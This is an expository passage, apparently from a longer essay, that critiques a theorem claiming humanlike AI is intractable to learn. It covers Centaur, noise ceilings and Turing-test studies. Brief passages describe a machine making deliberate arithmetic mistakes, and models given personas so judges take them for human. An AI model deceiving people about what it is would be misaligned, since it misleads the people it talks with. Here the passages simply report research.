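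### Where no fixed reply passes

The Ingenia Theorem still holds, because it concerns methods that work for every distribution, and on some distributions no fixed reply passes. In Hirahara's encrypted data, the secret bit is 0 as often as it is 1, so a program that always answers 0 is right half the time. Dylan16807 gives a simpler example in *AGI is far from inevitable*, a 2024 Hacker News discussion started by mpweiher. The task is to sort whole numbers into two categories, and the right category depends on encrypting each number with a secret key. If the two categories are equally common, a fixed answer again scores 50 per cent.

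Every fixed reply would fail on human conversation only if suitability were spread just as evenly across replies. In the 20-bit example, each of the million replies would have to suit about one situation in 100,000. Common replies such as "I don't know" and "Thank you" would have to be suitable only about as often as a sentence people almost never say.

Even that would not make the standard hard to meet, because a slightly longer program can give different replies to different kinds of situation. Suppose half of all situations are questions, "I don't know" suits 10 per cent of the questions and nothing else, and "I see" suits 20 per cent of the other situations but none of the questions. A program that always says "I don't know" would score 5 per cent, and one that always says "I see" would score 10 per cent. A program that checks for a question mark and uses the matching reply would score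 15 per cent.

The argument about averages applies within any such group of situations. If some reply suits questions more often than chance, a program can use it for questions and the best fixed reply for everything else. So the standard is hard to meet only if suitability is spread almost evenly across replies within every sizeable group of situations that a fast learner could pick out. Good encryption has this property by design. Guerzhoy notes that nobody has shown anything like it arising naturally in human behaviour.

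Van Rooij and colleagues therefore face a dilemma. If D is real human behaviour, the standard is easy to meet, because some replies suit far more situations than others. If D instead makes the standard hard to meet, no feasible observer can detect a connection between situations and people's responses to them. People who behaved like that could not hold a conversation, since nobody could tell a sensible reply from a random one.

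### What the score leaves out

The better-than-chance standard does not account for how often people choose each suitable behaviour, although these frequencies are part of the distribution that Dr. Ingenia set out to imitate.

One way to account for how often each behaviour occurs is to measure the overlap between people and the program. For each behaviour, the smaller of two proportions is counted, how often people show it or how often the program does, and the overlap is the sum of these. Identical patterns have an overlap of 1. If 95 pedestrians in 100 wait and five walk, a program that always waits has an overlap of 0.95 and one that always walks has 0.05. To reach 1, a program would have to sometimes wait and sometimes walk in the same situation, as a group of people does.

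A program that always replies "I don't know" would still beat chance easily if the standard measured overlap with human replies. If people give that reply 2 per cent of the time, the program's average overlap with them is 0.02. Guessing uniformly at random among a million replies, ten of them suitable, gives an overlap of at most about 0.00001.

Rare situations hardly affect the score, however much they matter. If one situation in 10,000 is an emergency, doing the wrong thing in every emergency lowers a program's score by only 0.0001. A program can have a nearly perfect score and still be "wrong in exponentially many situations", as van Rooij and colleagues conclude AI systems will be. If there are 2^100 equally common situations, a program that is right 99.99 per cent of the time is wrong in more than 10^26 of them.

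The standard also does little to test consistency over time. Van Rooij, quoted by a commenter in mpweiher's discussion, points out that people in a conversation may draw on something they said fifteen minutes or a year before. The bits that encode a situation can include this history, but the situations in D come from human lives, so Dr. Ingenia's program never has to continue a conversation that its own replies have spoilt. "I don't know" might suit one turn in twenty of an ordinary conversation. It would be suitable far less often after nineteen turns of "I don't know", but such conversations hardly ever occur in D.

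If D covers a group of people, a program can also switch between them. When asked where they grew up, one person might say Toronto and another might say Nijmegen, so both replies are suitable. A program that says Toronto in one situation and Nijmegen in another succeeds both times, although no single person would give both answers.

### Stricter baselines

Uniform guessing is a reasonable baseline when all answers are equally common. The best-known ImageNet test has the same number of photographs in each category, so a program that labels everything "goldfish" does no better than random guessing.

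When some answers are more common than others, researchers often compare a program with one that always gives the most common answer. If 900 of 1,000 emails are legitimate, a spam filter that lets everything through is right 90 per cent of the time. A filter that is right 91 per cent of the time would beat a coin toss by 41 percentage points, but it would be of little use because it would beat letting everything through by only one point.

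Another approach is to correct for the agreement that would arise by chance. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a widely used measure of this kind, Cohen's kappa, in 1960:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is how often two judges agree, and p_e is how often they would agree if each used every category as often as before but assigned it without regard to the case. Suppose one judge is a person who has sorted the 1,000 emails and the other is the filter that lets everything through. Then p_o and p_e are both 0.9, and kappa is 0. Any judge who always gives the same answer gets a kappa of 0 if the other judge's answers vary. Another filter marks 80 emails as spam, 60 of them correctly. It agrees with the person on 94 per cent of the emails, p_e is 0.836, and kappa is about 0.63.

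Kappa compares one answer with another, but its correction for chance also works when several behaviours are suitable. One can shuffle a program's replies at random among the situations and count how many are still suitable. Shuffling makes no difference to a program that always says "I don't know", so its advantage over this baseline is zero. The score of the program that checks for question marks falls from 15 per cent to 7.5, so that program does have an advantage. An advantage shows that a program's replies depend on the situation, but the dependence can be as crude as checking for a question mark.

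### Necessary and sufficient conditions

Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that they meant the standard only as a necessary condition for humanlikeness. They write that the program "need not have high degrees of human-likeness", and elsewhere that approximating human behaviour would not be enough to make an AI system a model of cognition. On this reading, every humanlike program meets the standard, and the impossibility proof is not weakened if many useless programs meet it too.

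One less carefully worded caption in van Rooij and colleagues' paper describes the goal as a program that is approximately humanlike "in the sense that" it picks possible behaviours non-negligibly better than chance. By that definition, a program whose only reply is "I don't know" can be approximately humanlike.

The reply defends the theorem but not the conclusion about existing AI systems. Being able to stand is necessary for running a marathon, but if everybody in a town can stand, that doesn't help to tell who can run one. Inferring that today's systems "fail to meet the low standard" requires assuming that no feasible method can meet it on human behaviour, and counting replies is a feasible method that very probably can. The single-reply program therefore adds to Guerzhoy's objection a reason to think human behaviour is an easy case at this level of accuracy. Its success is no evidence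 that engineers can build something humanlike, since it would pass whether or not they can.

There is no agreed sufficient condition for being humanlike that could replace the better-than-chance standard. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that many programs might differ from human cognition and still be "sufficiently human-like", but they don't say how much difference is too much. Guerzhoy thinks that if anyone ever demonstrates a human-level language system, they will probably do so before anyone formally proves that it is human-level.

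### Raising the baseline

Van Rooij and colleagues could also change the formula so that a program has to beat the best fixed reply, instead of a random guess, by ε(n). No single-reply program could then pass, and their proof would still work with one extra step.

The proof uses Perfect-vs-Chance, where the behaviour to predict is a single bit, so the best fixed reply is whichever of 0 and 1 is more common. In the chance case, no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. "Always 0" and "always 1" are short programs, so the two answers must be almost equally common. In the perfect case, one answer may be much more common than the other. The procedure can start by counting zeros and ones in a large sample. If one is clearly more common, the instance must be the perfect case, and the procedure can stop. Otherwise the best fixed reply scores about one half, so the new standard is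 almost the same as the old one and the rest of the proof still works.

The same step works for any fixed list of short, fast competitors, including the program that looks for question marks. The procedure tests each one on samples and answers "perfect" if any scores clearly above one half. The theorem therefore doesn't depend on uniform guessing, and van Rooij and colleagues could have proved it with a stricter baseline.

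Requiring programs to beat the best fixed reply, rather than chance, would weaken the easy-test argument, which depends on every humanlike program passing. Suppose a driver has to decide every second whether to brake hard, and braking is right 1 per cent of the time. A program that never brakes is right 99 per cent of the time. Another program brakes whenever it should but also brakes needlessly in 2 per cent of all seconds, so it is right 98 per cent of the time. Both easily beat a coin toss, but the second would fail the stricter test even though it drives much more like a person. And if "I don't know" is suitable almost everywhere, as on the permissive reading, even a perfect imitator could beat a program that always says it by only a tiny margin.

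The dilemma would also remain under the stricter standard. In the example with questions, the two-reply program scores 15 per cent and the best fixed reply scores 10, so the program passes this standard too. If the two-reply program became the new baseline, a program with twenty replies for common kinds of remark would probably beat it. Meeting the standard for human behaviour becomes infeasible only if the required score is higher than the best feasibly learnable program could reach, and the theorem gives no estimate of how well that program would score.

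## Models that predict human choices: where present systems fall between chance and human agreement

Van Rooij and colleagues infer from their theorem that today's AI systems "fail to meet the low standard" and will stay "off by light-years" however much they improve. They do not measure any system's advantage over chance. Other researchers have trained programs to predict what people will do, and we can use their results to check that inference.

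A program that predicts human choices could beat chance, match people on tasks like those in its training data, or match them even in tests designed to expose differences. The better-than-chance standard requires only the first.

### Centaur and its ten million choices

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, the best-known program of this kind. Centaur is Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, trained further on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments rewritten as plain text. Psych-101 contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. Each text covers one person's whole session, including the instructions, what appeared on each trial, what the person chose and what happened next.

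The extra training adjusted a small set of added parameters, equal to 0.15 per cent of Llama's original number, without changing the original ones. It was based only on errors in predicting the person's choices, not the surrounding text. Training took about five days on one graphics processor, so the procedure was feasible.

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90 per cent of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the other 10 per cent, who made almost a million choices in total. They also tested it on experiments that were not in Psych-101. One replaced the spaceship story used in training with a story about magic carpets. Another offered three sources of reward, while the most similar training experiments had two. A third asked logic questions based on a law-school admission test, although Psych-101 contains no experiments on logical reasoning.

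Centaur assigns a probability to each possible choice. Its score is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the choice the person made. Lower scores are better, and a program that gives k options equal probability scores ln k, or about 0.69 for two options. On the held-out participants, Centaur scored 0.44 and the original Llama scored 0.58. Specialised cognitive models, which psychologists design for one kind of task, scored 0.56, and Centaur beat them in all but one experiment.

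### From scores to an advantage over chance

The better-than-chance standard doesn't fit most of these experiments as it stands. When people choose between two gambles, some pick each one, so both choices are behaviours that humans may display. Every possible behaviour is then suitable, which the formal problem rules out, and even a coin toss would always be correct. A stricter test avoids this by requiring the program to predict what a particular person chose on a particular trial. With k options, the chance level is then 1/k.

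If a program picks its answer at random using Centaur's probabilities, its success rate is the average probability that Centaur gave to people's actual choices. This is at least e^(−score), because an ordinary average is never lower than a geometric one. A score of 0.43, for example, means a success rate of at least about 65 per cent.

The table shows this conversion for six tasks. The scores for the two new tasks come from the published paper, and the scores for the other four come from an earlier version, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), *Centaur*.

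| Task | Options | Guessing | Specialised model | Llama | Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between gambles | 2 | 50% | 52% | 59% | 65% |
| Money now or more later | 2 | 50% | 52% | 48% | 65% |
| Magic carpets (new story) | 2 | 50% | 54% | 53% | 60% |
| Odd one out of three objects | 3 | 33% | 44% | 32% | 45% |
| Three sources of reward (new structure) | 3 | 33% | 38% | 54% | 66% |
| Four slot machines with changing payouts | 4 | 25% | 40% | 41% | 50% |

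These percentages are minimum success rates, except in the guessing column. Centaur beats chance by at least ten percentage points in every row, including the two tasks that were not in its training data.

Llama's figures are weaker. On two tasks its guaranteed success rate is below chance, although its real rate may be higher because the score heavily penalises confident mistakes. General-purpose chatbots may predict people less well than the raw language models they are built from. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) cites a 2026 finding by Binz and colleagues that the further training that turns a language model into an assistant makes its behaviour less humanlike.

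### The noise ceiling

No program could name every choice correctly, because people vary. If 75 per cent of people choose gamble A and nothing distinguishes them from the rest, the best prediction is always A, and it is right 75 per cent of the time. Researchers call this limit the noise ceiling, the best score any model could reach on a set of human responses. A model's position between chance and the ceiling is

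(accuracy − chance level) / (noise ceiling − chance level)

With two options, chance accuracy is 0.5. If the ceiling is 0.75, a model with an accuracy of 0.65 has covered 0.15 of the 0.25 between chance and the ceiling, or 60 per cent. A model with an advantage of 0.0001 over chance has covered 0.04 per cent. If the required advantage is 0.0001, both models meet the better-than-chance standard.

In the odd-one-out task, people judge which of three objects is least like the other two. In 2020 Martin Hebart and colleagues published a model that predicts these choices almost as well as human agreement allows. They estimated the ceiling on accuracy by showing the same sets of objects to many people and measuring how often those people agreed, which was about 67 per cent of the time. Chance was 33 per cent. The model was right about 65 per cent of the time, roughly 92 per cent of the way from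 chance to the ceiling.

Centaur is harder to place on this scale. In most of the experiments, what a person sees depends on their earlier choices, so people rarely face exactly the same situation. Binz and colleagues could estimate a ceiling for only two experiments, the gambles and the choices between money now and more money later. Centaur scored well above the ceiling in both.

This is possible because the estimate ignores what earlier choices reveal about a person. Suppose half of all people always take the safe gamble and the other half always take the risky one. Nobody can correctly predict a stranger's first choice more than half the time, but after seeing it, anyone can predict the rest. When Binz and colleagues made Centaur predict each response without the earlier ones, it reached only about half of the estimated ceiling, about the same as the specialised models. Much of its success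 on these two tasks therefore depends on inferring how a person tends to choose from their earlier responses.

Oh and Gobet looked for a ceiling differently, by varying model size and the amount of training data. They trained fourteen models, from 135 million to 14 billion parameters, on Psych-101. Each took 3 to 49 hours on one graphics processor. Size made little difference on held-out participants. The eight models they mainly compared, the smallest with 0.6 billion parameters, scored between 0.509 and 0.537, close to the 0.524 of their reproduction of the full-sized Centaur. Each doubling of the training set improved the 14-billion-parameter model's score by less than the one before, from 0.016 for the first doubling to 0.008 for the fourth.

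Oh and Gobet suggest using such models to estimate the noise ceiling, so that psychologists can see how much their theories could improve. They acknowledge that the training method, rather than human variability, may stop the models from improving. The estimate also can't show how humanlike the models are, since a model that defines the ceiling scores 100 per cent of it by definition.

A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so a random legal move matches a player's choice about 3 per cent of the time. In 2020 Reid McIlroy-Young and colleagues released Maia, a set of neural networks each trained on 12 million online games at one level of skill. Maia predicts about half of the moves made by players at its level. Stockfish, a much stronger engine designed to win rather than to imitate people, matches at most about 40 per cent. Maia-2, a 2024 successor that covers all levels with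 one network, reached about 53 per cent.

Nobody knows the noise ceiling for most chess positions, because two players rarely face the same position after the opening. Maia would do better on the original standard than on this matching test, because any move that people might play would count as suitable under the original standard.

### Tests designed to expose differences

Van Rooij and colleagues cite the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers, who argues for severe tests, meaning tests that a model would probably fail if it were not really like people. Predicting responses to ordinary photographs is not a severe test of a vision model, because the model may rely on different features than people do. An experimenter can check this by changing one feature at a time.

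Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested people and neural networks on pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Among answers that named either the shape or the texture, people's answers matched the shape 96 per cent of the time. The figure for a standard network trained on ImageNet was 22 per cent, even though it classifies ordinary photographs far better than chance. The gap varies between networks, and a much larger Google network from 2023 reached 87 per cent.

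Van Rooij and colleagues also cite a study of language models by Vittoria Dentella and colleagues. In the version published in 2024, seven models and 400 people answered simple comprehension questions about short texts. For example, they read that John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary, then had to say whether Mary deceived Lucy. The models as a group performed at chance, changed their answers when asked again, and made mistakes that people don't make. The models date from 2024 or earlier and are far weaker than today's.

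A program that performs at chance on every question of this kind can still pass the better-than-chance standard, because rare situations hardly affect the average. Severe tests can show that a system is unlike people, but they are poor evidence that it fails this standard.

Centaur's critics mostly accept its prediction scores but question what they mean. Russ Poldrack, a cognitive scientist at Stanford, told The New York Times that Centaur was the first model to do all these tasks "in a way that's just like a human subject" (*Scientists Use A.I. to Mimic the Mind, Warts and All*). In their commentary *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues agree that Centaur predicts people better than existing models and call Psych-101 a valuable resource, but they dispute what Centaur contributes to a theory of the mind. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also questions whether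 reproducing behaviour indicates that a model works like human cognition.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the text of the four tasks on which Centaur fits people best. In one version, they replaced the instructions with an order to answer J every time, whatever else the text contained. A person following this order would always press J, but Centaur kept predicting the choices that people had made under the original instructions, and did so better than the specialised models on all four tasks. The same happened when Liu and Ding deleted the instructions. When they left only the list of past choices, Centaur still beat the specialised models on two of the four tasks. Its predictions were less accurate in all three versions than with the original text.

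Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on statistical patterns in the data instead of understanding the task. The deletions are better evidence for this than the false order to answer J, because the text after that order still showed a participant pressing various keys on trial after trial. Anyone predicting that participant's next choice would reasonably conclude that the participant was ignoring the order. It would be fairer to give the order to real people and compare their choices with Centaur's.

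*Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, by Xie and Zhu, raises a related concern, that Centaur could get most of its accuracy from past choices alone. Oh and Gobet checked this with their own models on 27 experiments. They measured how much of a model's improvement over even guessing remained after they removed part of the text:

| What the model received | Share of improvement kept |
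|---|---|
| Full text | 100% |
| No instructions | 84% |
| Minimal instructions, with vague placeholders for what people saw and won | −12% |
| Minimal instructions and past choices only | −26% |

Removing the instructions hurt predictions little, as Liu and Ding had found. But replacing details with phrases such as "a shape" or "some points" made the models predict worse than if they had given each option equal probability. Past choices were enough for prediction on the sequential tasks that Xie and Zhu had examined, but not on average. Part of the drop may have occurred because the altered text was strange, since a model that only lacked information could still give each option equal probability. Even so, the result is hard to explain if the models only continue patterns in past choices.

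Centaur has another weakness when it has to make the choices itself. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, distinguish predicting a person's next choice from generating a whole series of choices. Suppose someone plays one slot machine for 55 rounds and then another for the remaining 45. A program that always predicts a repeat of the previous choice is right in 98 of the 99 rounds after the first, but if it plays the game itself, it never changes machines.

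Namazova and colleagues had Centaur play a game in which one machine paid out 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and the rates swapped after 50 rounds. People and animals usually switch machines within several rounds of such a change. Centaur switched only weakly on average, and in some runs it never did. The original Llama behaved more like their comparison learning model than Centaur did, even though it was worse at predicting that model's choices.

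They also tested Centaur on a card-sorting task that was not in its training data, where players must work out a hidden rule and notice when it changes. Centaur made far more errors than people. In a third task, people explore more when they have more rounds left to use what they learn, but Centaur did not reproduce this effect. Binz and colleagues had reported better results on the same task, with Centaur earning an average of 54.1 points in their simulations, compared with 52.8 for people, and exploring to a similar degree. The two groups looked at different measures, and a program can earn a humanlike total without making humanlike choices.

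Centaur can also perform too well to match people. Bowers told *Science* in 2025 that it could recall 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, while people typically recall about seven.

These tests give good reason to doubt that Centaur behaves like a person outside familiar conditions. But it still predicted the choices of people who weren't in its training data better than chance, and the better-than-chance standard doesn't require a program to generate a humanlike series of choices.

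### Longer situations and finished programs

Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that none of these scores bears on their theorem. Whether an advantage is non-negligible depends on how it changes as situations get longer, and Centaur is one finished program tested on situations of limited length. A single number, such as its advantage of 0.15 on the gambles, doesn't show how the advantage changes. Their paper also allows for success at small n.

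This answer is correct about the mathematics, but it undermines van Rooij and colleagues' claim about existing systems. If a result on a fixed set of tasks cannot show that a program meets the standard, it cannot show that the program fails it either. The statement that today's AI systems "fail to meet the low standard" would then be neither true nor false of Centaur or any other finished program. Van Rooij and colleagues would have to replace it with a claim about training methods, for example that today's methods would lose their advantage over chance in predicting human behaviour as situations grew longer. The theorem doesn't establish that claim unless human behaviour is one of its hard cases, which Guerzhoy disputes.

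If the better-than-chance standard is instead applied to finished programs at their actual size, the claim becomes testable. The results for Centaur, Maia and Hebart's model contradict it on the tasks researchers have measured.

Laboratory tasks and chess are only part of human behaviour, which is a fair objection to calling Centaur a model of the human mind. It is a weaker defence of the proof, because a program can pass the standard by beating chance on a small, fixed share of situations and guessing on the rest.

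It is also unclear whether Psych-101 counts as a case of small n, because the theorem gives no length at which learning becomes infeasible. Oh and Gobet report a median session length of 4,183 tokens (the words and word fragments that language models process), which is roughly 71,000 bits at about 17 bits per token. Much of the text is repetitive, so a compact description would be shorter.

Only experiments can show how today's methods cope with unfamiliar situations. Oh and Gobet tested their models on 18 experiments that were not in the training data. The eight main models, which had been almost equal on familiar experiments, scored from 0.788 to 1.033 on the new ones. Only three of the fourteen trained models beat the best model without behavioural training, whereas all fourteen had done so on familiar experiments. This suggests that much of what these models learn is specific to the tasks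 they were trained on. However, the largest model in each family still did best on the new experiments, and Oh and Gobet saw no sign that the benefit of size was levelling off.

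## The Turing test: asking that the judge do no better than chance

In the Turing test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person, and the machine passes if the judge does no better than chance. The better-than-chance standard instead requires the program itself to do better than chance.

### Turing's game and the 70 per cent figure

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began with a game in which a man and a woman answer typed questions from a judge in another room, who has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the judge and the woman tries to help. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the judge would be wrong as often as before. He was therefore comparing the machine with a man playing the same game, not with a fixed percentage.

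The often-quoted figure of 70 per cent comes from a prediction later in the paper. Turing expected that in about fifty years, computers would play so well that an average judge would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, point out that this was a forecast, not the pass mark. A judge who is right 70 per cent of the time still does much better than chance, so a machine could fulfil the prediction and remain fairly easy to recognise.

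### What "indistinguishable" means

Cryptographers have an exact definition of what the judge is supposed to be unable to do. A judge examines a sample of behaviour and answers "person" or "program". The judge's advantage is the absolute difference between two probabilities:

|Pr["person", if a person produced it] − Pr["person", if the program produced it]|

People and the program are computationally indistinguishable if this difference is negligible for every judge that runs in polynomial time, and statistically indistinguishable if it is negligible even for judges with unlimited computing time.

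The largest advantage that any judge could have is called the total variation distance:

TV = ½ Σ |P(b) − Q(b)|

Here P(b) is how often people show behaviour b, Q(b) is how often the program does, and the sum runs over all behaviours. The distance is 1 minus the overlap between the two patterns, so identical patterns have a distance of 0.

Suppose that 95 in 100 people at the pedestrian crossing wait and five walk. If a program always waits, its probabilities of waiting and walking each differ from people's by 0.05, so the total variation distance (TV) is 0.05. A judge who sees one pedestrian, equally likely to be a person or the program, can be right at most ½ + TV/2 of the time, or 52.5 per cent. If the program always walks, the distance is 0.95 and the best judge is right 97.5 per cent of the time.

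A small distance grows as the judge sees more crossings. Among 100 people at the crossing, there is a 99.4 per cent chance that at least one walks. A judge who watches 100 crossings can therefore be right 99.7 per cent of the time when telling people from the program that always waits.

A judge with limited time may be unable to detect even a large total variation distance. Suppose a cipher stretches a secret 100-bit key into a string of 1,000 bits. It can produce at most 2^100 of the 2^1,000 possible strings, so its distance from a truly random source is almost 1. A judge with unlimited time could tell the two apart by trying every key, but if the cipher is secure, no fast judge does noticeably better than guessing.

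### Suitable replies that give a program away

A judge can catch a program even if it never says anything a person wouldn't say. Suppose the judge asks for a number between one and ten, and the program always answers seven. Seven is a suitable reply, and if 30 per cent of people choose it, the judge learns little from hearing it once. But ten people would all choose seven only about six times in a million. If the judge questions ten witnesses and they all say seven, the judge can be almost certain that they are not ten people.

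Turing thought that a machine might also give itself away by being too good at arithmetic, and expected it to make deliberate mistakes. In Turing's sample dialogue, the witness is asked to add 34,957 to 70,764, pauses for about 30 seconds, and answers 105,621 instead of the correct 105,721.

Unsuitable replies matter much more over a whole conversation than in an average success rate. A program that gives an unsuitable reply in one exchange out of ten has a success rate of 90 per cent, far above what the theorem requires. If these slips are independent, it has only a 35 per cent chance of getting through ten exchanges without one. A judge who notices every slip, and guesses when there is none, would be right about 83 per cent of the time against a human witness who never slips. At a slip rate of 5 per cent, the judge would be right 70 per cent of the time, as in Turing's prediction. To bring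 the judge down to 51 per cent, the program could slip only about once in 500 exchanges.

### The test as an interactive proof

A single conversation may go well by luck. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) argues that repeated tests can still establish a general ability, and compares them to interactive proofs, which Goldwasser, Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985. In an interactive proof, a prover convinces a verifier by answering questions that the verifier chooses at random. For example, a prover might claim that two large networks have different shapes. The verifier secretly picks one, relabels its points at random and asks which network it was. If the shapes were the same, the prover could only guess, and would answer correctly in all ten of ten rounds about once in 1,000 attempts.

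Shieber compares the Turing test to an interactive proof, but only as an analogy. The machine is the prover, and the claim to be proved is that it can respond sensibly in at least half of all possible conversations. Suppose the judge samples 100 conversations at random and the machine responds sensibly in more than 75. If the claim were false, the chance of this result would be below about 1 in 500. With 1,000 conversations and the same proportion, it would be about 1 in 10^27.

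This version of the test measures something close to the theorem's success rate, since it counts how often a response is suitable. But it counts whole conversations, and its pass mark is one half instead of slightly better than random guessing.

Shieber was answering the philosopher Ned Block, who had imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible stretch of conversation up to an hour long. The machine would pass an hour's test by looking up its replies, but hardly anyone would call it intelligent. Shieber argued that the table of replies would be too big to exist. At about one bit of information per character, there are more possible conversations of 670 characters than bits the universe could store, even on a generous estimate of 10^200 bits. A machine that can handle any conversation of about 140 words, less than a minute of speech, must therefore be doing something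 other than looking up answers.

### Language models before human judges

Jones and Bergen ran the best-known recent experiments, first posting results in 2025 and then reporting them in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026). They recruited 126 undergraduates in San Diego and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. In each game, a judge exchanged text messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then chose which one was human. The analysis covered 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages.

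Some of the language models received only the rules and background information. Others were also told to act like an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules, was included to check whether the judges were paying attention. In a later experiment, 205 Prolific workers played 396 fifteen-minute games.

| Machine | Minutes | Judge chose the machine | Judge was right |
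|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 5 | 73% | 27% |
| LLaMA 3.1 with persona | 5 | 56% | 44% |
| LLaMA 3.1 without persona | 5 | 38% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 5 | 36% | 64% |
| ELIZA | 5 | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 5 | 21% | 79% |
| GPT-5 with persona | 15 | 59% | 41% |
| LLaMA 3.1 with persona | 15 | 56% | 44% |
| ELIZA | 15 | 17% | 83% |

Jones and Bergen conclude that the three models with a persona passed, because judges were no better than chance at identifying the person. Turing predicted only that judges would be right no more than 70 per cent of the time. GPT-4.5 and LLaMA met that lower standard even without a persona, although judges still identified the person more often than they would have by guessing.

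By the cryptographic definition, GPT-4.5 with a persona did not pass. Judges were right only 27 per cent of the time, so reversing their verdicts would identify the machine 73 per cent of the time, which is better than chance. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that this difference could count as a failure of indistinguishability. They answer that people also vary in how human they seem, and that judges compare each witness with their expectations of how people and machines behave. For example, some judges chose ELIZA as the human because they thought an AI system wouldn't be so rude.

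LLaMA's result is closer to chance and not clearly different from it, but the true rate may still differ from chance. The 56 per cent in the longer experiment comes from 151 games and is compatible with a true rate from about 48 to 63 per cent. Estimating the rate to within one percentage point would take nearly 10,000 games.

### The same conversations before other judges

The results also depend on the judge. Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Turing Bench*, gave 557 pairs of transcripts from the five-minute games to automated judges. The original human judges had been right in 54.6 per cent of these games. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was right 77.9 per cent of the time, and GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI-generated text, 89.4 per cent, though neither could ask its own questions.

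No judge was best against every machine. GPTZero was right only 59 per cent of the time when the machine was ELIZA, probably because ELIZA's text doesn't have the statistical patterns of a language model. Claude recognised ELIZA every time, but its accuracy dropped to 59 per cent against models with a persona. The automated judges were newer than the models they judged, so these figures may not hold for more recent models.

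In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) distinguish two reasons why a judge might fail. The texts may contain too little information about who wrote them, or the judge may miss information that is there. More than 3,800 people compared pairs of short written answers to questions about stories, one by a person and one by GPT-4 or GPT-5. They did better than chance against both models but found GPT-5 harder to detect. A simple statistical model that used features such as length, spelling mistakes and punctuation could separate GPT-5's answers from people's 92.5 per cent of the time, so the difficulty arose mostly because the judges missed information that was in the texts. The statistical model is itself a fast judge, so its success also means that GPT-5's answers were not computationally indistinguishable from people's.

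Imitating a particular person is harder than passing as human, because the program can't take its replies from different people. Wellyanto and colleagues built a system from ten years of one author's private messages and tested it on 20 of the author's friends and colleagues, who picked the real author over the system in 13 of 20 games. That result is consistent with guessing but, with so few games, it is also consistent with judges who are right 80 per cent of the time.

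### Humanlike output and humanlike process

Even a perfect result in all these tests would tell us only about what a machine says. Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, call two systems weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and argue that the Turing test checks only for this. They think intelligence lies in the process of trying, failing and revising, which a finished answer doesn't show. In their view, Centaur, the model trained on ten million human choices, is at most weakly equivalent to humans.

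Block's table is the extreme case of producing the right outputs by the wrong process. Shieber's argument excludes the table because of its size, but many programs of a realistic size could give the same replies by different methods, and a conversation may never distinguish them. Someone who wants a model of human thinking therefore needs other evidence, such as how long each step takes or what kinds of mistakes occur during the process.

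Turing had considered the opposite worry, that a machine might fail the test because it thinks very differently from a person. He answered that this need not trouble anyone if a machine does manage to play the game well. On this view, passing is evidence of thinking, but failing is not evidence against it.

### What carries over between standards

If only programs that beat chance can pass a standard, the easy-test argument shows that the theorem's hardness result also applies to that standard, provided that the data are the same. A limit on total variation distance is such a standard. People always choose behaviour that a person might choose, so a program whose average distance from them is 0.1 must do so at least 90 per cent of the time. That easily beats chance unless random guessing is nearly as successful. The Ingenia Theorem therefore also rules out a fast method that finds close imitations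 within the size limit for every distribution.

A Turing test with feasible judges isn't necessarily stricter in this sense. Suppose a person answers yes-or-no questions by encrypting each question with a secret key, and a program does the same with a different key. If the cipher is secure, no fast judge who lacks the keys can tell them apart. But the program matches the person's answer only half the time, so it fails the better-than-chance standard. Passing the Turing test implies beating chance only if the judge can recognise unsuitable behaviour.

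Meeting the looser standard doesn't show that a program would meet the strict one. For example, a program that always says "I don't know" very probably beats chance on human conversation, but a judge would recognize it as a machine within a few turns.

A theorem about human behaviour itself might therefore need a stricter standard than the one van Rooij and colleagues chose. Suppose people did something in one situation out of 100 that no feasible learner could reproduce. A learned program could still beat chance, but it would fail a standard that allowed unsuitable behaviour in only one situation out of 1,000. Under that stricter standard, a few patterns that no feasible learner could reproduce would be enough for a proof.

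The judge would have to recognise these patterns. Digital signatures, for example, are easy to check but hard to learn. A person with a secret key can sign any message and anyone can verify the signature, but forging one is believed to be infeasible, however many signed messages the forger has seen. A judge who asked for a signature would expose any program that had learnt only from samples. But the person's twin, without the key, would fail too, so failing this test would have little to do with being unlike a human. A convincing theorem would need a pattern that people in general can produce, that judges can check and that feasible learners cannot pick up from examples.

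### What a stricter standard would have to specify

Such a theorem would have to define the judge. Requiring a system to fool every polynomial-time judge is precise, but it excludes systems that fool people yet can be detected by counting their punctuation marks. Turing had something closer to an average person in mind, but "an average person" has no mathematical definition. The standard would also have to specify how many conversations the judge sees, what the judge knows about the witness, and whether the judge can use software.

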